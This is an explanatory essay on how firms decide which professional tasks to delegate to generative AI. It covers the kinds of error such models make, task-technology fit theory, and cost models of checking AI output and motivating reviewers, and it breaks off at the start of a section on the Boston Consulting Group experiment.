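# Which Professional Tasks Tolerate Errors by Generative AI, and How Firms Sort Them

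## Generative errors and the theory of task-technology fit

Generative models produce text, images or code in response to a request in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, law firms, banks, consultancies and many other employers have adopted them, mostly for drafting, summarising, research and programming. The models' mistakes tend to read as well as their correct answers. Employers therefore have to decide which tasks to give a model outright, which to give it only if a person checks the result, and which to leave to staff. This sorting depends both on how often the model makes mistakes on a given task and on how much harm a mistake does once somebody uses the output.

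Task-technology fit, a theory of the match between tools and work, has been part of business computing research since the mid-1990s. It partly explains why the same tool helps with one job and hinders another. But it assumes that users can tell how well a tool suits their work, and generative models make that assumption doubtful.

### Why the mistakes read well

A large language model, the type of generative model behind most office tools, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats. Predicting well requires considerable knowledge. For example, a model must have learned the name of Australia's capital to reliably finish a sentence about it. When a fact appears thousands of times in the training text, the most likely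 continuation is nearly always true.

Rare facts are harder for a model to learn. The training text may contain the holding of a minor appeal decision once, or never, but it contains a great many legal citations, each with two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page and a year. The model therefore learns the form of a citation far better than the details of a particular case. It can then produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist, by the same steps that produce a genuine one.

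Later stages of training can make generative errors more or less common. Developers have people or other programs grade the model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers with high grades. If a lucky guess earns full marks and "I don't know" earns none, the adjustment favours guessing. Many systems in use in 2026 also run searches and review their drafts before answering, which removes a lot of made-up material. The remaining errors are still hard for readers to spot, because a model's prose is about equally polished whether the content is right or wrong. Bad work by a human colleague often has visible signs, such as a vague paragraph or a table that doesn't add up, and reviewers learn to slow down at those points.

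### Four kinds of error

A generative error is a fault in a model's output that matters for the task. Four kinds occur in professional work, and they differ mostly in what a reader must do to notice them.

The best-known generative error is invention, usually called hallucination, in which the output presents something that does not exist as real. For example, a litigator asks for a precedent on when a limitation period starts to run and gets a judgment that no court handed down, with plausible parties, a court and a page reference. Anyone who looks the case up will discover that it doesn't exist in a minute or two.

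Omissions are harder to see, because everything on the page may be true. Suppose lawyers for the buyer of a company ask a generative model for every supplier contract that lets the supplier terminate if the company is sold. The model correctly lists eleven contracts but misses a twelfth, whose termination clause is in a schedule at the back. Reading the list carefully will not reveal the missing contract, so someone has to search the original contracts again.

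In a misreading, the source exists but the output gets its content wrong. For example, an analyst asks how much debt a company must repay next year, and the output gives a number from the accounts, but from the column for the year before. A reviewer who only confirms that the cited page exists will miss the error.

Generative AI can draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. For example, a consultant might ask it whether a client should close a warehouse. The output has the right rent, volumes and transport costs but recommends closure, counting the rent as a saving even though the lease binds the client for another six years. To catch this error, the consultant has to redo the reasoning and know the business well enough to do so.

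A remedy for one kind of error may do little for another. Retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model documents from a trusted source to answer from, mainly reduces invented content. A model given the right contract can still skip or misread a clause.

### Error tolerance belongs to the task

Whether a fault counts as an error, and how much error a task can bear, depends on what the output is for. Error tolerance is how often, and how badly, output can be wrong before using the model costs more than it saves. For example, an analyst might have a model summarise a company's annual report, and the summary might leave out a pending lawsuit. The summary is adequate as private notes for a first meeting, because the analyst will read the full report before advising anyone and will find the lawsuit then. But if the same summary goes into a prospectus, the document investors rely on when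 they buy a company's new securities, investors may pay too much, the firm may have to compensate them, and nobody can recall the copies that people have already acted on.

The model and its output are the same in both cases. The cases differ in who relies on the summary, whether anyone will check it again, and whether a correction can still arrive in time. A model can therefore be judged accurate enough only for a particular use. A better model makes fewer errors, so it meets the tolerance of more tasks, but it does not raise any task's tolerance.

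Tolerance for errors also depends on how much work the model saves. If it saves a week, a firm can spend a day finding and fixing its mistakes and still come out ahead. If it saves five minutes, checking may use up the whole gain even when the errors are trivial. A task can thus have low tolerance because a mistake would be ruinous or because there was little work to save. A formula for the cost of an error can make this trade-off exact.

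*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) offers some evidence on how people set such thresholds. It defines accuracy much as tolerance is defined above, as output that matches what the user wanted within a margin that depends on the stakes and the effort of correcting mistakes. In September 2024, Besanson and Todeschini surveyed 300 English-speaking adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia through the panel company Prolific. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how important accurate output was in the AI-powered tools they used at work and, separately, in private life.

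Of the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% called accuracy "extremely important" at work and 8.8% called it that in private life. The shares who called it at least "very important" were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for private life, and the average ratings were 3.86 and 3.08. The top rating was given only for work by 29 respondents and only for private life by 3.

People say they are stricter about accuracy at work, and the gap is too wide to put down to chance. But the questionnaire did not define "accurate", so one respondent may have meant no errors at all and another may have meant answers good enough to trust. Besanson and Todeschini wrote their definition afterwards, to interpret the replies. A rating of "very important" also cannot be converted into a number of acceptable mistakes per hundred summaries, which is roughly what a firm would want to know. Nor did the questions single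 out generative models. They asked about "AI-powered tools", which could include many other kinds of software, and a related question about private life gave navigation apps as an example.

The sample figures also seem inconsistent. The main comparison leaves out 130 people, 43.3% of the total, because they lacked at least one of the two answers. But the appendix reports that 14.0% gave no answer to the work question and 14.3% gave none to the private one, so at most 28.3% could have lacked an answer. Either at least 45 people were left out for another reason, or one of the figures is wrong.

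Respondents who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to demand more accuracy from it there than at home. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that heavy users may have grown comfortable with occasional errors. That is possible, but the measure records only the difference between the accuracy people demand at work and at home, so heavy users who demand high accuracy in both places would produce the same result.

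Besanson and Todeschini acknowledge that the split between work and home is only a rough proxy for stakes. Work includes both surgical decisions and internal memos, and private life includes both pension choices and playlists. A firm that set a single accuracy standard for "work" would apply it to tasks that differ enormously in how much error they can tolerate.

### Task-technology fit

Sorting tasks depends on how much error each task can tolerate and on how well the tool does it. The standard reference on the second question is *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, published in *MIS Quarterly*, in which Goodhue and Thompson (1995) sought to explain when computer systems make people better at their jobs. Earlier researchers had mostly taken one of two approaches. Some studied why people take up a system and assumed that more use meant better work. Others studied whether a system's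 features suited a task, often without measuring performance. Goodhue and Thompson combined the two approaches and argued that a technology improves performance only if people use it and it fits the tasks it supports.

The theory of task-technology fit defines fit as the degree to which a task's requirements, a tool's capabilities and the user's abilities match. A spreadsheet fits a cash-flow forecast well and a contract negotiation badly, and it fits the forecast even better when the user is an accountant who knows the formulas. Fit improves performance by making each hour with the tool more productive and by giving people a reason to use it more. But use also depends on other factors, such as habit, what colleagues do and whether the employer requires the system, so people will use a compulsory system a lot even if it fits badly and does little to improve their performance.

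The full chain was too complicated to test at once, so Goodhue and Thompson tested a reduced version in which the individual's abilities no longer appeared separately. More than 600 people in two companies rated the systems they worked with. The questionnaire covered eight dimensions of fit with 34 questions, answered on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. TheoryHub, an online reference work on academic theories hosted at Newcastle University, gives the number of questions for each dimension and its Cronbach's alpha, a reliability score of up to 1 that shows how closely the answers to questions on the same dimension correlate.

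| Dimension of fit | What users rated | Questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the data is current, relevant and detailed enough | 6 | 0.84 |
| Locatability | How easily they can find the data they need | 4 | 0.75 |
| Authorisation | How easily they can get permission to see it | 2 | 0.60 |
| Compatibility | Whether data from different systems can be combined | 3 | 0.70 |
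| Ease of use and training | How easy the system is, and whether training is on offer | 4 | 0.74 |
| Production timeliness | Whether scheduled reports and runs arrive on time | 2 | 0.69 |
| Systems reliability | Whether the system is up and working | 3 | 0.71 |
| Relationship with users | How well the computing department understands and serves them | 10 | 0.88 |

The list reflects the concerns of an office in the early 1990s, with a central computing department and a few large databases. Six questions covered quality, the item closest to correctness, and ten covered relations with the computing department.

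Goodhue and Thompson called their model "moderately supported". According to TheoryHub's *task technology fit*, a review by Davit Marikyan and Savvas Papagiannidis, fit explained 14% of the variation in how well people felt they were performing, while use explained only 4%. This finding set the theory apart from work that treated adoption as success. Fit explained only about 2% of the variation in use.

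The word "felt" is needed because users reported their own performance. *Task-technology fit*, a page on TheorizeIt, a wiki of information systems theories, notes this. The performance measure had two questions and a reliability of 0.61, near the bottom of the range in the table. The same people judged both the fit and the benefit. Anyone generally pleased with the system would tend to score both high, and that alone would produce some of the link.

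### Later work, and the idea of misfit

Some parts of the theory have held up better than others. Staples and Seddon (2004), in *Testing the technology-to-performance chain model*, applied the model to one group that could choose whether to use a system and another that had to use it. Fit strongly affected performance in both groups. This is relevant to generative AI because some employers let staff decide whether to use it, while others build it into everyone's software.

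The eight dimensions did less well. TheoryHub reviews one study, of systems for managing a company's computing architecture, in which only four of the eight affected use, and another, of knowledge-management technology, in which only output quality and compatibility did. Because of such uneven results, many researchers dropped the separate dimensions and asked users a few general questions about whether the tool suited their tasks. This made the theory easier to apply but less informative, because a manager can see what to fix from a low score on "systems reliability" but not from a low score on "suits my work."

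In *Integrating the Expanded Task-technology Fit Theory and the Technology Acceptance Model*, Howard and Hair (2023) separated two kinds of misfit between a tool and a task, too few features and too many, and tested how each related to people's acceptance and use of a technology. Too few features made a difference beyond the general rating of fit, but too many made no significant difference to anything they measured.

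Counting a generative model's features does not show how well it fits a task. A missing feature is usually obvious, because the user looks for the button and it is not there. A general-purpose model responds to almost any request, so it rarely seems to lack features, even for tasks it does badly. An accountant who asks one to reconcile two ledgers will get a reconciliation, but it may be wrong.

### Where generative models strain the theory

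Nearly all the evidence above comes from asking users. Goodhue (1995), in *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems*, defended this practice by arguing that users can judge fit successfully, and reported strong support for the claim from a survey of 259 users in nine companies. The claim is plausible for the systems of the time, because users could tell when a monthly report was late or the stock database was down.

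Users' ratings were only loosely related to their actual results. Goodhue, Klein and March (2000), in *User evaluations of IS as surrogates for objective performance*, noted that almost nobody had compared the two, and ran a controlled experiment to do so. The experiment used two objective measures of performance, and ratings of fit tracked only one of them.

Users of a generative model are in a worse position. They can detect three of the four kinds of error only by checking the source, and the fourth, a wrong conclusion, only if they can work through the problem independently. A lawyer who receives the list of eleven contracts has good reason to rate the tool highly, because it was quick, the list was clear, and each entry was correct. The rating will be sincere, but it will reflect only what the lawyer could see. Experiments with consultants have found the same problem, with people relying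 on a model in a task where it misled them.

The theory also rated a tool's fit against a user's whole portfolio of tasks. That makes sense for a stock database, which serves each user in much the same way every day. But a generative model may be excellent at summarising a contract and poor at comparing two versions of it, and a single score describes neither ability accurately. The theory similarly treats performance as an average. A tool that speeds up a hundred memos and puts one false statement into a prospectus could score highly for fit and still lose the firm money, because the theory doesn't account for the size of a rare loss. Error tolerance has to be added to the theory to cover such losses.

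Goodhue and Thompson could treat the technology as fixed during their survey, but generative AI products can change within months. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a questionnaire study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook, ran from November 2024 to April 2025. The product went through eight dated rounds of updates in that period, so people who replied in November and people who replied in April rated different versions of the tool. An update can also make the tool worse at a particular task while improving its average performance, so a firm cannot assume that a fit it established before an update still holds.

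Recent studies that apply the theory to generative AI mostly still use questionnaires. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe their study as combining task-technology fit with a theory of people's confidence in their own abilities. They recruited through online communities and Facebook advertisements in November 2024 and kept 336 of 539 responses. A little over half of the respondents had jobs, and more than a third were students. Respondents rated their workload, the usefulness of AI tools and their own ability to use them, and reported how many hours a week they used them.

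Usefulness had the strongest association with hours of use (a standardised coefficient of 0.33), followed by confidence (0.22) and workload (0.11). Together the three explained 26.9% of the variation in hours. However, the survey did not measure fit directly or ask whether the output was correct. The four items on usefulness asked respondents whether the tools improved their performance, efficiency and productivity and were helpful in general. Someone who spent ten hours a week producing summaries with undetected omissions could have given the highest rating on all four. Yang and colleagues write that generative AI suits some tasks and not others, but their design did not allow them to identify which.

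Makkonen, Salo and Pirkkalainen (2023), in *The Effects of Job and User Characteristics on the Perceived Usefulness*, came closer to the task side of the theory. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 338 people who had used AI chatbots at work, and asked how much creativity, variety, specialisation and social contact their jobs involved. The theory implies that a chatbot should seem more useful in varied, creative jobs and less useful in specialised ones. These job characteristics had relatively weak effects on perceived usefulness, but perceived usefulness strongly predicted whether people meant to go on using the chatbot.

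The more likely explanation seems to be that a job is too coarse a unit, though the fit between chatbots and work may also matter less than the theory implies. A tax lawyer and an advertising copywriter both write routine emails, and both have tasks that a model would do badly, so differences between the two jobs largely average out. The two studies don't show which explanation is right, because neither measured the quality of the output.

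Goodhue, Klein and March suggested that users' ratings might follow performance more closely if users received feedback on how they had done. Most office work with a generative model provides little such feedback. A contract the model missed may come to light only when the supplier walks away, perhaps a year after the deal closed, and nobody then goes back to lower the score they gave the software. A firm that wants its staff to judge well which tasks the model fits has to produce the feedback itself, by running the model on work where the firm already knows the answer and showing staff what the model got wrong.

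## What an error costs and when checking pays

A firm can weigh a model's errors against the work it saves by comparing the full cost of three ways to do a task: a person does it alone, a model does it and the firm uses the output unchecked, or a model does it and a person checks the output first. The firm needs seven quantities for this comparison, most of which it will know only roughly.

| Symbol | Meaning |
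|---|---|
| C | What it costs to have a person do the task |
| h | The share of the person's outputs that contain an error |
| p | The share of the model's outputs that contain an error |
| L | The cost of an error that nobody catches before the output goes into use |
| V | The cost of checking one output |
| q | The detection rate, or share of the model's errors that the check catches |
| R | The cost of repairing an error that the check has caught |

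The average cost per task is then:

| Way of doing the task | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Person alone | C + hL |
| Model, unchecked | pL |
| Model, checked | V + pqR + p(1 − q)L |

The cost of checked work has three parts. The firm pays V to check each output. In a share pq of tasks, the output is wrong and the reviewer catches the error, so the firm also pays for a repair. In a share p(1 − q), the reviewer misses the error and the firm bears the full loss. The comparison leaves out the model's fee, which is usually small beside these costs.

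Checking beats using the output as it comes when V + pqR + p(1 − q)L is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves V + pqR < pqL, and therefore:

V < pq(L − R)

A check is worth having if it costs less than the chance that it catches an error multiplied by the saving from each catch. That saving is L − R, the loss the error would cause minus the cost of repairing it. If the repair costs more than the loss, no check is worth having, however cheap.

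The rule does not include C, so firms cannot use it to decide whether to use the model at all. Under the rule, checking a model's draft can be better than trusting it even when having a person write the document from scratch would cost less than either.

### A tagline and a court brief

Two examples with invented dollar figures show how much tasks can differ. In both, the model's output is wrong 20% of the time (p = 0.2), a reviewer catches 90% of its errors (q = 0.9), and a person working alone is wrong 1% of the time (h = 0.01).

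The first task is an advertising tagline. A copywriter costs 200, a check costs 20, a repair costs 20, and a bad line that slips through costs 50, perhaps because the client sends it back. The second task is a court brief. A lawyer costs 2,000, a check costs 400, a repair costs 200, and an error that reaches the court costs 50,000. The last column shows the same brief with a much better model, which is wrong once in 200 briefs.

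| | Tagline | Court brief | Court brief, p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 200.50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Model, unchecked | **10** | 10,000 | **250** |
| Model, checked | 24.60 | **1,436** | 425.90 |

Checking the tagline costs 20 and saves 5.40 on average. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 6, so a better reviewer would not make this check worthwhile. The agency should use the line unchecked or glance at it for a few seconds, which has a much lower V.

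For the brief, the check costs 400 and saves 8,964. Errors that the reviewer misses account for 1,000 of the remaining 1,436. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would save the firm 498 per brief, more than the 400 it would save if the check were free.

Checking the model's draft of a brief is the cheapest option only while reviewers catch more than about 79% of errors. Below that rate, it is cheaper to have the lawyer write the brief alone, although checking the draft is still better than filing it unread until detection falls to about 4%. A firm that adopts checked delegation for its briefs therefore assumes that its reviewers catch at least four in five errors, which only experiments with real professionals can test.

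If the brief's other figures stay fixed, the cheapest way to produce it depends on the cost of an error. Unchecked delegation is cheapest if an error costs less than about 2,400, and checked delegation is cheapest from there up to about 156,000. Above that, the lawyer should work alone, because 2% of checked briefs are faulty, compared with 1% of those the lawyer writes alone. Keeping the work where errors cost the most for people can therefore make financial sense, but only if people make fewer errors than a checked model does. If the model were wrong 5% of the time, only 0.5% of checked briefs would be faulty, and writing them by hand would not be justified however much an error cost.

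In the last column, the model's error rate falls to 0.5%. The check then costs 400 and saves only about 224, so the firm should file the brief unread even though a mistake would still cost 50,000. Checking saves more than it costs only when the error rate is above p = V/(q(L − R)), which is about 0.9% here, or one faulty brief in 112. That threshold is the task's error tolerance when nobody checks the output. It falls as the cost of an error rises. If a faulty brief cost 500,000, the tolerance would be about 0.09%, and the firm should keep checking at an error rate of 0.5%.

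### How much checking to buy

Checking often takes up much of the time that the model saved. OpenAI's study *GDPval* (2025) compared the speed of models and experts on professional tasks, first without and then with the time an expert needs to review the model's output and redo failures. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of the study described the best models as about 100 times faster than experts, but that GPT-5's speedup fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once review and redoing were included. Newer models need less redoing, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had never made a mistake. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because *GDPval* did not count the time somebody would normally spend reviewing an expert's work. The formula C + hL also leaves out that time.

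So far V and q have been fixed. Lijo instead lets the reviewer choose how long to check. Suppose a reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find an error when there is one, and the chance of still having missed it falls exponentially with time. After V minutes the detection rate is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The first minute then has a chance of about p/κ of turning up an error, and finding one saves L − R, so checking is worth starting only if p is above κ/(L − R). This is the rule V < pq(L − R) applied to a very short check. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to sort out if it escapes, so the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%.

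Above that threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%. With these figures, a draft with a 20% chance of being wrong warrants about 16 minutes of checking and one with a 2% chance warrants about 4, but the released work is wrong 0.85% of the time in both cases. A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its drafts are good enough to go unchecked. This result holds exactly only if detection follows the exponential curve and the reviewer reads the whole draft. With other detection curves, Lijo found that the released error rate drifted as the model improved.

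In the same model, making errors quicker to find reduces both the errors released and the total cost. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested one way of doing this on six document-heavy financial workflows, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling balances, using four families of AI models. When the tool only did the task, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to check, so they had to check everything. When it also cited its source and gave its confidence for each item, they could check only the 49% of items with the lowest confidence, and the remaining errors affected no more than 1% of items in 17 of 20 set-ups.

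Ahuja then had the tool review its own answers. This cut the share of answers to check to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, and the 1% limit held in 16 of 20 set-ups. Ahuja treats that result as a failure of self-review, though the two versions differ by only one set-up. The broader conclusion is better supported. Where checking is much cheaper than doing the task, as in copying fields out of a contract, a tool pays even if a person checks all of its output. Where checking costs nearly as much as making the judgement, V approaches C and the tool saves little.

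Checking only the doubtful items assumes that p varies from one output to the next. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) arrive at a similar division, in which the AI handles the cases where it is confident and the uncertain ones go to people, who also see its prediction. They found that showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. The approach fails if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. When Ahuja's tools summarised long filings, their stated confidence scored 0.52 at separating right claims from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

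Checking a sample of the claims in a long document is a poor substitute for checking them all. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims. They find that a check that turns up no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy in a longer document, especially when errors are sparse. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and the reviewer checks ten at random. If four are false, the reviewer has about a 70% chance of finding at least one and being alerted to the rest. If only one is false, which can be enough to get a lawyer into trouble, the chance of finding it is 25%, far below the 79% required for the brief in the earlier example.

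### When the worker's choice is not the firm's

The comparison of costs assumes that whoever chooses how to do the task also pays for the errors. In most firms, an employee makes that choice and the firm pays most of the cost of any errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation.

In their model, a worker chooses the probability d of delegating each task to the AI and the effort s to spend checking the result if the AI does the task. Both range from 0 to 1. A worker who spends no effort on checking detects no errors. Additional effort raises the detection rate by progressively smaller amounts, because the obvious faults turn up early and the rest require recalculation or an expert's opinion. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, and this second attempt can also fail, unlike the repair in the simple formula.

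The worker's utility is the benefit of a correct result times its probability, minus the loss from a wrong result times its probability, minus the worker's effort in doing, checking and redoing the task. The firm's utility has the same form, but its benefit and loss are larger, and it includes only part of the worker's effort. The worker chooses d and s based on their own utility, and the firm's utility depends on those choices.

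Workers differ in two abilities. Verification reliability is how much detection a given amount of checking effort buys. Efficiency is how cheaply the worker does the task by hand. Huang and colleagues use these default numbers:

| | Worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a correct result | 8 | 14 |
| Loss from a wrong result | 6 | 12 |
| Share of the worker's effort that counts as a cost | 1 | 0.3 |

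The worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The AI costs nothing to run, and doing the task by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − efficiency).

A worker with a verification reliability of zero finds no errors in the AI's output, however long they check. If that worker's efficiency is 0.5, doing the task by hand costs 2.5 and gives them 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating it gives them 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, so they delegate. The firm's utility, however, is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 when the worker does the task by hand and 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 when the AI does it.

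Huang and colleagues describe a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is. Using it lowers accuracy, a loss of 1.4 to the worker, but saves effort that the worker values at 2.5. For the firm, the same drop in accuracy is a loss of 2.6, and the saved effort is worth only 0.75. They set the firm's standard at 6.4, the minimum value a worker must bring, and with access to the AI this worker no longer meets it.

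Small differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour. Each extra bit of delegation changes a worker's utility by the same amount, so delegating everything or nothing is always best. Workers therefore work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. With the default numbers, a worker who cannot check does everything by hand if their efficiency is slightly above 0.72 and delegates everything if it is slightly below. The worker is almost indifferent at that point, but delegating lowers the firm's utility from about 7.1 to 4.9.

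A better AI can therefore leave the firm worse off. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who cannot check its output and has an efficiency of 0.8 switches from working by hand to delegating, because delegating is worth 3.8 to the worker and working by hand is worth 3.5. The firm's utility drops from 7.2 to 6.2. A small improvement in checking can also do some harm. At the same efficiency and the original 65% success rate, a worker whose verification reliability rises just above about 0.35 starts to delegate and check. The firm's utility then falls from 7.2 to about 7.0, because the worker's checks are too weak to make up for the AI's mistakes. A larger gain in reliability leaves the firm better off.

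The switch is abrupt because the model assumes that every bit of delegation is worth the same. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of delegation, some workers delegate part of the time and the switch becomes smoother, but the worker's interest still differs from the firm's.

Huang and colleagues chose the default numbers to make these effects visible, so the figures don't show how often the effects occur. They also fitted the model to data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on 17 cases (44.7%), the AI alone on 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI's help on 15 (39.5%), in about a third less time. The fitted detection rate is 9%, and the model implies that this clinician should work without the AI. But with so few cases, one more or one fewer correct reading would change the detection rate greatly, and the paper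 presents the exercise as an illustration.

### Paying people to check a model that rarely errs

A firm could try to close the gap by paying workers to check. If it can observe their effort, for instance through records of which sources a reviewer opened, it can reward that effort directly. In the model of Huang and colleagues, this leads some workers who would otherwise delegate to AI without checking to check its output. Usually the firm sees only whether the result was right, so it may pay for correct results instead.

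Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argue that paying people to check an AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox in their 2025 SSRN working paper of the same name. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes the argument for managers. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

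Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each correct output. A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns it whenever the AI was right. Careful checking affects the bonus only when the AI was wrong, which happens with probability p, so the expected gain from catching more errors is the bonus times p times the increase in the detection rate. If the AI's error rate halves, the bonus must double to motivate the same effort.

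Yin and colleagues use a simple example in which the detection rate equals the reviewer's effort, and effort costs the reviewer half its square. To get a detection rate of 0.9, the firm must offer a bonus of 0.9/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The bonus is 4.5 per output when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and 180 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The effort costs the reviewer about 0.4 in both cases.

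Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that depends only on the accuracy of the outputs must grow without limit as p approaches zero, even with random spot checks or bonuses for a good overall record. With complicated schemes, the required pay might grow much more slowly than 1/p.

According to Wharton's summary, a rational firm might delay better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. A firm would then pay for human attention only where errors are likely.

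Because of the paradox, V has to include the cost of getting somebody to check properly. If that cost rises as the AI improves, the firm stops checking sooner than the formula with a fixed V implies. The problem is worst where errors are rare but so expensive that checking would still pay, as with the brief whose errors cost 500,000.

The paradox in the version by Yin and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption that the payment can never be negative. If the firm could charge the reviewer 180 for every error that got through, the reviewer would have the same reason to be careful, and at an error rate of 0.5% the charge would average only 0.09 per output. Few employees would accept such a contract. But a lawyer who may face court sanctions or lose a job over one bad filing already faces a similar penalty, so the paradox probably applies less to lawyers than to people who label data for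 a fee. The model also assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, so it can't test the claim in Wharton's summary that professional norms cannot sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in the AI's output in a small share of tasks, for which it knows the right answer, and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting one. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how often the firm plants errors and hardly at all on how often the AI makes them. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 18 for each correction achieves the same detection rate of 0.9 and costs an average of 0.81 per task, however good the AI is. The planted errors have to look natural, so the firm could, for example, reuse the AI's past mistakes.

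The method was developed for data labelling, and the experiments calculated reviewers' effort from the model instead of measuring it. A law firm that tried the method would also need a reliable way to remove, before filing a brief, any planted citation that the reviewer missed.

The worry that AI will weaken people's effort predates chatbots. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied how a firm chooses whether a person or an AI should make a decision. The AI's choices may suit the firm better, but the firm also has to keep the person motivated to learn about the problem.

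### Unknown error rates and other people's losses

All these calculations assume that p is known. In practice, a firm can learn p only by having people audit samples of the output for each task, and the workers who decide how carefully to check are often guessing its value.

Misjudging an AI's ability can cancel the benefit of a better model. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project. A more capable AI lets the worker spend less time on each project and complete more of them. But a worker who overrates the AI puts in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI then reduces their combined output. If the worker underrates the AI, output still improves, but more slowly.

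Lijo's figures show the same imbalance. A reviewer who underestimates the model's error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes. A firm that is unsure of p should lean towards the higher estimate.

Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test didn't directly measure how people behave, but it shows that false confidence alone can be enough to let errors through.

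Qi and Wang cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine may never learn, even with experience, whether it is better than they are. For instance, a supervisor who always overrides the machine never finds out whether its answer would have been right.

The firm may not pay all of L itself. Suppose that a faulty brief still costs 50,000 in total, but that 48,000 of this falls on the client, who loses the case, and only 2,000 on the firm. The firm's expected cost is now 400 for an unchecked brief and 476 for a checked one, so it saves 76 by not checking, while the client's expected loss rises from 960 to 9,600. In this example, a firm that considers only its own costs stops checking once others bear more than about 95% of the loss. Outside penalties can shift some of that loss back to the firm.

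The average loss also doesn't show how much losses vary. If nine faulty briefs in ten do no harm and the tenth costs 500,000, the average is still 50,000, and the formulas give the same answer as if each one cost 50,000. A large firm can absorb a 500,000 loss, but a small practice might close, so it could reasonably pay for checks that the formulas don't justify.

When several models work in sequence, an error can also pass from one step to the next. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for such chains, similar to V < pq(L − R), under which a more thorough check is worth adding if its extra cost is less than the extra loss it prevents. But checking a step's input catches only errors from earlier steps. If a lawyer verifies a model's research and the model then misstates it in the draft, somebody still has to read the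 draft to catch the mistake.

Finally, the formulas hold people's skill constant. In a model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn mainly from cases where the AI fails. A more reliable AI fails less often, so people must do a larger share of the work unaided to keep their skill. In this model, radiologists, whose AI is good, must do more than nine in ten cases unaided. If a law firm's juniors stop writing briefs, its reviewers in ten years may not catch the 90% of the AI's errors assumed in the estimate of 1,436 that made checked delegation the cheapest choice.

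## Experiments with consultants

The best-known attempt to measure how often professionals make mistakes with and without help from generative AI took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, in May and June 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. It appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, two and a half years after the first working paper.

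The consultants used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered at the end of April 2023, then the most capable model available. Much better models have since replaced it, so the experiment shows only what one model could do at the time. It is still good evidence of how skilled people behave when a model gives them a well-written wrong answer.

### The jagged frontier

GPT-4 often defied people's expectations of which tasks it would struggle with, because people tend to expect a machine to struggle with whatever they find difficult themselves. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the BCG study, gave an example in his newsletter One Useful Thing in September 2023. GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but kept getting the length wrong when asked for a poem of exactly 50 words, though the two tasks might seem about equally hard. It made this mistake because it processes text in fragments that don't correspond to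 words.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a "jagged technological frontier". A task is inside the frontier if people do it better with AI help and outside if they do it worse. Which side a task is on depends on the people as well as on how well the model does the task alone. A model that is right 70% of the time could help a group that is right 50% of the time unaided and harm a group that is right 85% of the time.

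Where the frontier lies also depends on how one measures the result. At BCG, consultants who used AI wrote better memos but reached worse conclusions.

### Two sets of tasks and three groups

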